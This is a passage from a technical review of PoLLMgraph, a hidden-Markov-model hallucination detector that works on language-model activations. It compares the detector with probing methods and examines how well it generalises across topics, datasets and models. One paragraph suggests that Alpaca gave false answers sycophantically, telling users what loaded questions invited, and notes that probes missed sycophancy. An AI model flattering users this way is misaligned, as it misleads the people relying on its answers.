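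The probes' use of the last layer seems to matter less than the number of labels. In one later test on Vicuna-13B, reported in *HD-NDEs* (2025), SAPLMA scored 0.71 at its best layer and 0.68 at the last. That difference, like the one Azaria and Mitchell found, is much smaller than the gap of 0.18 or more between PoLLMgraph and the probes with 82 labels.

### Evidence that the whole answer matters

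Zhu and colleagues' table contradicts their conclusion that all their variants consistently beat the other white-box methods. Of the 16 MM results (two versions, four models and two question sets), three fall below the best probe and two tie with it. On Vicuna's HaluEval answers, for instance, the two MM versions score 0.62 and 0.64, and Internal State scores 0.65.

PoLLMgraph attributes its lead over probes to "temporal information", meaning the order of the states. If that were the main reason, the Markov model (MM) should do well, because its score uses order. With the Gaussian mixture, the MM beats the best probe by 0.05 to 0.09 on TruthfulQA but is roughly level with it on HaluEval. The paper also concludes that the hidden Markov model (HMM) does better than the MM, which holds for every language model and both question sets. On TruthfulQA, switching to the HMM adds another 0.12 to 0.15,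 even though the HMM's score, as printed in the paper, ignores order.

Most of the improvement over the probes comes from the step that drops order from the score, so "temporal information" is probably the wrong explanation, or at least an incomplete one. Order may still be useful, since the MM may have too few labelled answers to learn its transitions well.

*HD-NDEs* offers a better test of whether the rest of the answer matters. It treats the activations of successive tokens as points on a continuous path and uses neural differential equations, in which a neural network learns how a quantity changes from moment to moment. In the version that follows the tokens most directly, a latent vector $z$ evolves as

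$$z(t) = z(0) + \int_0^t f(s,z(s))\,dY(s),$$

where $Y$ is a smooth curve through the PCA-reduced activations and $f$ is the learned network. Each token moves $Y$, and $f$ determines how that movement changes $z$. A final linear layer turns the resulting vectors into a probability that the statement is false. Two other versions replace the curve with ordinary time, and one of them also adds random noise.

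The margin over SAPLMA depended heavily on the data. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored 0.81 to 0.89 across six models, and the version with noise, which was the best overall there, scored only 0.01 to 0.04 higher. The other data paired short statements with false near-copies, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". SAPLMA scored 0.52 to 0.69 on these, and the version that follows the tokens averaged 14 percentage points higher. On statements about inventions, with Gemma-2-9B, that version scored 0.84 and SAPLMA scored 0.59.

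The nearly identical true and false statements often end in the same words, so the last token's activation may barely differ between them. The question-answering pairs are much easier for a last-token probe, because the researchers chose the true and false answers that differed most in wording. Using the whole sequence seems to help most when the error comes early and has little effect on the activations at the end.

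It is less clear that order produces the gain. The version with noise did about as well on the near-copies as the version that follows the tokens, yet the noisy version's printed equation uses the activations only to set the starting point $z(0)$. *HD-NDEs* also has no baseline that averages the activations over the statement. It may not be independent support for the idea behind PoLLMgraph, since the two papers share two institutions, the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer FOKUS.

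In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) built a detector that links each token to the earlier ones the model attended to. Removing the links lowered its AUC-ROC from 0.75 to 0.71 in detecting hallucinated tokens in news summaries. For whole answers to maths problems, which is closer to PoLLMgraph's task, the score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. Relations between tokens seem to carry some information, but not enough in this case to explain a lead as large as the HMM's.

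### Scores from different papers are hard to compare

SAPLMA's performance depends heavily on the test setup. For Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna at 13 billion parameters, it scored 0.64 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA in the PoLLMgraph paper and 0.85 to 0.89 in *HD-NDEs*. Both tests used the last layer, but in the PoLLMgraph tests the models wrote their own answers and the probe had 82 labels, while the *HD-NDEs* tests used ready-made answers chosen to look different.

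Detectors can score much higher on ready-made answers than on answers the model writes itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval's answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely, which is close to what the probes achieve in the PoLLMgraph paper. Zhu and colleagues tested models on their own answers, so their results are more relevant to real use. A score above 0.9 on ready-made HaluEval answers is not enough to establish that a probe would beat PoLLMgraph.

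Papers also treat refusals differently. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, and Li and colleagues leave them out. A detector that gives every evasive reply a low hallucination score would perform better under TruthfulQA's rule and worse under Janiak and colleagues' rule, even though it recognises false claims equally well in both cases.

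Answer length is another possible shortcut. In *The Illusion of Progress*, ranking answers by length, with longer ones judged more likely to be false, gave an AUC-ROC of 0.64 to 0.73 on three question-answering datasets. Some more elaborate detectors may largely be measuring length too. Scores from one that analyses the activations of repeated answers had a correlation with length of 0.83 for a Llama model and 0.89 for Mistral.

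PoLLMgraph could be sensitive to response length because the HMM adds up a weight for every token. TruthfulQA's rule on evasions makes this more plausible, since evasive replies are often short. Zhu and colleagues report no length baseline and do not average the score over tokens. Either check would be easy to run, and without them it is uncertain how much of the reported 0.83 to 0.88 comes from length.

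Searches of the preprint literature, but not the wider web, found no study that reruns PoLLMgraph. *HD-NDEs* mentions it as related work but does not test it. The most similar method with published results is LUNA, which scored lower. OpenHalDet's code would be convenient for an independent test because it stores the activations from each layer and lets researchers add a detector without regenerating the answers or labels.

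## Whether it works on other questions, datasets and models

In the main comparison, each detector was trained on a model's answers to some questions from a dataset and tested on the same model's answers to other questions from that dataset. A company that ran PoLLMgraph on a live service would also get questions on topics missing from its reference data and questions in other formats, and it would eventually switch to a new version of the model. Zhu and colleagues tested PoLLMgraph on new topics in two experiments and also tested it across two fairly similar datasets, but they did not test whether a detector trained on one model works on another.

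### New topics

In the first experiment on topics, Zhu and colleagues trained the HMM on 15 of TruthfulQA's 38 categories, all subjects such as law, health, history and nutrition. They tested it on the rest, which include misconceptions, misquotations, the paranormal and logical falsehoods. Across all the unseen categories, the AUC-ROC was 0.67 for Llama-13B and 0.70 to 0.72 for the other three models. In the six categories reported separately, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.75.

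The training categories contain 36% of the questions, or about 294. If the detector learned from the answers to all of them, it had more than three times as many labels as in the main experiment, where it scored 0.83 to 0.88 with 82 labels. Training on the topics being tested seems to matter much more than having extra labels from other topics.

The scores for single categories vary surprisingly little. The 23 unseen categories average about 23 questions each, so sampling error alone should move an AUC-ROC by around 0.1 either way, but all 24 scores (six categories, four models) fall within a range of 0.09. Some of the six categories may be larger than average and so have less sampling error, but the overall scores are safer to rely on.

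The second experiment varied the share of categories that supplied reference answers:

| Categories covered | Llama | Alpaca | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Nine tenths | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Even with 90% of the categories covered, the scores are 0.04 to 0.08 lower than with full coverage. It is unclear whether the test answers came from all categories or only the missing ones. If they came from all categories, the drop for Llama-13B would mean that the detector was close to guessing on the few that were missing.

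With 25% of the categories, PoLLMgraph beats the probes but not RV(QG), a black-box method in the appendix that needs no labels. RV(QG) scores 0.73 on Llama and 0.76 on Llama 2, in both cases 0.02 more than the HMM. Zhu and colleagues still conclude that PoLLMgraph surpasses other leading methods even with this share of the categories.

Topics may matter so much for at least two reasons. Lin and colleagues wrote nearly half of TruthfulQA's questions to resemble earlier ones, so a random tenth of the set probably contains questions similar to many of the test questions. Some topics may also lead to false answers more often than others, in which case a detector could score well by recognising the topic, without any information about whether a particular answer is true.

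Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut of the second kind in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the tasks that involved turning structured data into prose, and in about half of the question-answering and summarization tasks. Flagging every data-to-prose answer and nothing else gave an AUC-ROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a detector built on attention patterns and changes to activations within layers. A detector can easily learn this shortcut from activations, since a logistic regression on the last token's activation identified the data-to-prose tasks perfectly.

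The equivalent check for PoLLMgraph would be to rank each false answer only against factual answers from the same category. Zhu and colleagues do not report this check for their main results.

### From one dataset to another

Zhu and colleagues also trained each white-box detector on one question set and tested it on the other. The ranges below cover Alpaca-13B and Llama2-13B, the two models they used:

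| Detector | HaluEval to TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| HMM, grid | 0.76–0.77 | 0.69–0.72 |
| HMM, Gaussian mixture | 0.74–0.75 | 0.64–0.68 |
| MM, grid | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.63 |
| MM, Gaussian mixture | 0.71–0.72 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Internal State | 0.62 | 0.61–0.62 |
| ITI | 0.62–0.63 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Latent Activation | 0.57 | 0.54–0.58 |

The HMM still outperforms the probes, although on Llama 2's HaluEval answers the Gaussian mixture version leads by only 0.02. On TruthfulQA, the HMM scores 0.10 to 0.14 lower when trained on HaluEval than when trained on TruthfulQA, while no other detector drops by more than 0.05. When the HMM is trained on TruthfulQA and tested on HaluEval, the grid version's score barely drops and the Gaussian mixture version's drops by 0.06 to 0.08.

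An HMM trained on HaluEval does at least as well on TruthfulQA as one trained on a quarter of TruthfulQA's own categories. So perhaps 0.75 of the HMM's score comes from something that carries over between question sets, and the remaining 0.1 or so from having seen the right topics. This division is rough because Zhu and colleagues don't say how many HaluEval answers they trained the HMM on; a tenth of that set would be 1,000.

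The two datasets are also fairly similar. Both consist of short factual questions, with no requests for summaries, code or long explanations. The same language models answered both sets, and the same GPT-3 judge labelled the answers. If the judge has a consistent bias, or if longer answers are more often false in both sets, a detector that relies on either pattern will transfer well between them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they need broader datasets, and particularly tests where the reference data are narrow or differ greatly in meaning from the new answers.

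### Detectors that fail on new data

Other detectors have done poorly when the test data differed more from the training data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and every method scored between 0.48 and 0.55 over the whole dataset. The methods were SAPLMA, ReDeEP, logistic regression, random forests and a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. They did not test PoLLMgraph. Some errors in RAGTruth are also of a different kind, because an answer there can be wrong by contradicting its source document.

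Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) had similar trouble with factual answers in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They trained on two of three kinds of question (trivia, medical exam and school mathematics) and tested on the third. With Gemma 3 12B, a linear probe scored 0.51 to 0.57. Their own method, which inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input before probing it, scored 0.52 to 0.63.

Smaller changes of subject can also lower a detector's scores. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) trained detectors on three general question-answering datasets and tested them on biomedical questions. SAPLMA scored 0.55 to 0.64 across four models, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 when trained on biomedical answers. Two other white-box methods, MIND and P(IK), scored 0.45 to 0.66.

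Yao and colleagues traced much of this failure to the question. An answer's activation $h_A$ carries information about the question, whose own activation is $h_Q$, so a probe can learn features that only make sense for the topics in its training data. Their remedy is to subtract the part of $h_A$ that points in the same direction as $h_Q$:

$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q.$$

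A classifier using only $v_\perp$ scored 0.72 to 0.78 on the biomedical questions. PoLLMgraph could make the same subtraction for each token before clustering, which might keep tokens from being grouped into abstract states by topic.

Some results are more encouraging. Frasca and colleagues call their graph-based detector's performance on unseen datasets promising. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering data after training on RAGTruth. HaluEval may be an easy test, though, because many detectors score highly on its ready-made answers.

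None of these studies directly shows how well PoLLMgraph would transfer. Its transfer scores are well above chance, but even the simple probes scored 0.54 to 0.63 in the same tests, which suggests that moving between TruthfulQA and HaluEval is a milder change than moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD. The HMM's lead in the milder test is a reason to include it in a harder one, though it would be rash to expect a score of 0.75 there.

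### What the abstract states may be tracking

The HMM's mistakes offer some clues about what transfers. Zhu and colleagues give word scores for 11 of Alpaca-13B's answers to TruthfulQA, and the HMM misjudged five of them. Because they picked the examples, we can infer little about how often it makes mistakes, but the mistakes fall into two groups.

The detector classified three false answers as factual. When asked for a fact that only Trump fans know is true, the model answered that "Barack Obama was born in Kenya", and no word scored above 0.03. The other two answers were that the government is hiding extraterrestrials and that scientists are covering up parallel universes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that open-ended questions like these produce answers that the detector treats as normal.

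The detector also flagged two answers that the judge had labelled factual. One was that Napoleon's height of 5 feet 6 inches was average for his time, where "height" scored 0.74 and "5" scored 0.69. The other was that watermelon seeds are generally harmless but can feel unpleasant in the mouth, where "unpleasant" scored 0.96. Zhu and colleagues attribute these mistakes to unusual combinations of words, and propose training the language model on more text that contains such combinations.

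If they are right, some abstract states track how familiar the wording is. That would be a serious weakness, because popular myths are more familiar than obscure truths. But the HMM must be using something else as well, because token entropy also responds to unexpected wording and was barely better than guessing on TruthfulQA.

The three missed falsehoods also all answer questions that invite a false claim. Alpaca may have been telling the user what they seemed to want to hear, and the activations behind such an answer could differ from those behind an ordinary error. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives this idea some support. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the types together worked well on every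 one. More varied reference answers might therefore fix part of PoLLMgraph's problem with loaded questions.

PoLLMgraph's states could also simply reflect a token's position in the answer. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that describe images, where invented objects tend to appear late in the description. Predicting hallucinations from position alone gave an average AUC-ROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best of five white-box detectors. When a prompt broke this pattern, the detectors that depended on position fell almost to chance. Those detectors use attention or the similarity between activations, so they are quite different from PoLLMgraph, but position would be an easy baseline to add.

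### LUNA ranks the two models the other way round

The closest thing to a second trial of PoLLMgraph's approach came before it. LUNA also reduces activations with PCA, groups them into abstract states, and fits either a Markov chain or an HMM. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings. Their results for hallucination were:

| Task | Model | Mean AUC-ROC | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7B | 0.67 | 0.71 |
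| TruthfulQA | Llama2-7B | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13B | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13B | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Summarizing code (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13B | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Summarizing code (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13B | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The code results suggest that the general approach can work outside question answering, on tasks where a "hallucination" is a program that fails its tests or a poor summary. But the figures overstate its performance, because Song and colleagues included only the settings for which transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal answers. On TruthfulQA, a fifth of the settings for Alpaca and a third for Llama 2 met this criterion. The 0.90 is also the best of many attempts on a set of only 164 programming problems.

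The five best settings for each task all used the Markov chain, even though 135 of the 180 settings used an HMM. In PoLLMgraph's main comparison, however, the HMM always beats the Markov chain.

Part of the explanation is that the two methods use their Markov models differently. LUNA gives each abstract state the average truthfulness of the answers it appears in, then averages those values over the tokens of a new answer. This doesn't require transition probabilities, and it is close to simply counting states per label, which Zhu and colleagues left out of their comparison. LUNA's best TruthfulQA scores, 0.69 and 0.71, are about the same as those of PoLLMgraph's Markov model with a Gaussian mixture.

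The real disagreement is therefore about the HMM. LUNA's HMMs never reached the top five, so none of the HMMs in that ranking can have scored much above 0.70 on TruthfulQA, whereas PoLLMgraph's scored 0.83 to 0.88. Song and colleagues suspect that learning latent states on top of abstract states hurts performance, but this can't be true in general, because PoLLMgraph has the same two layers.

Several differences might account for the gap. PoLLMgraph's models were larger, with 13 billion parameters against 7 billion, and the activations may have come from different layers. LUNA assigns each state an average truthfulness, while PoLLMgraph compares how common the state is under each label. LUNA also averages over tokens, while PoLLMgraph adds up evidence across them, so only PoLLMgraph can benefit from differences in answer length. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because PoLLMgraph's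 Markov model also adds up evidence and scores far lower than the HMM. Running both scoring rules on the same activations would help identify the cause, but nobody has done this yet, and only one paper supports the HMM's large advantage.

### New models

Zhu and colleagues tested one model outside the Llama family, T5-11B. It has an encoder that reads the question and a separate decoder that writes the answer, while Llama models do both with a single stack of layers. The HMM scored 0.73 to 0.76 on TruthfulQA and 0.72 to 0.74 on HaluEval, and the probes scored 0.57 to 0.64. The procedure therefore works on a second architecture, though its lead on TruthfulQA is smaller than with the Llama models.

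Zhu and colleagues refitted PoLLMgraph for every model, so their results don't show whether a detector fitted on one model works on another. They name later fine-tuning as a gap in their evidence, since it could change what the internal representations mean. As a first test, they could have fitted the detector on Llama and applied it to Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of Llama that they already had.

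A PoLLMgraph fitted to one model would almost certainly fail on an unrelated one, because its PCA directions and clusters describe the first model's activations, and the same coordinate has no shared meaning in the other. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in other detectors, using eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The detectors were trained on two families and tested on the third. SAPLMA and three other trained detectors averaged 0.49 to 0.52 over seven datasets, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval. PoLLMgraph was not one of these four detectors.

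CHORD averaged about 0.79 to 0.83. It describes an answer by how pieces of its activations at different layers and tokens relate to each other, such as how far apart they are, because these relations vary less between models than the activations do. During training, it repeatedly treats one of the known models as new and favours changes that also help on that model. Without this step, its average on the smallest Llama model fell from 0.79 to 0.71, about the same as the best detector that needed no training.

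An easier option is to refit PoLLMgraph from scratch for each new model. Most of the fitting needs no labels, and 82 labelled answers are enough for the rest if they cover the right topics. A company that replaces its model twice a year could do this with little effort, but it would be a nuisance for a company that fine-tunes a separate version for every customer, because each version would need its own refit.

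PoLLMgraph may not need a full refit for fine-tuned versions of a model. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) transfers scores for the truthfulness of individual attention heads from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants, for example from Vicuna-7B to the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a related result for probes. But a small shift in activations could move many tokens into different clusters, so PoLLMgraph may be more fragile than a linear probe, which depends on a single direction.

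Another option is to use one fixed model as the detector and run the other models' answers through it. Mrykhin and Malykh found that this works on trivia questions, even between the Qwen and Gemma families. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but for any given set of answers, the largest detector was usually best. *Grounding Probes* takes the same approach. Adapting it to a different detector model takes under an hour of computation per model, plus a search for the best layer if the architecture is unfamiliar.

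The model that reads the answers may not need to be larger than the one that wrote them. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the token where a hallucination begins. Their best classifier located these tokens slightly better from the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model reading Mistral-7B's answers than from Mistral's own activations. They treat the result as preliminary because it comes from a single run with 57 such tokens in the test set.

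PoLLMgraph could also use one open model's activations for every answer, including answers from closed models. But if this worked, it would weaken the idea that a model's own state transitions drive its hallucinations. If a second model's activations are just as useful, the detector may mostly be picking up what any capable reader could notice in the text.
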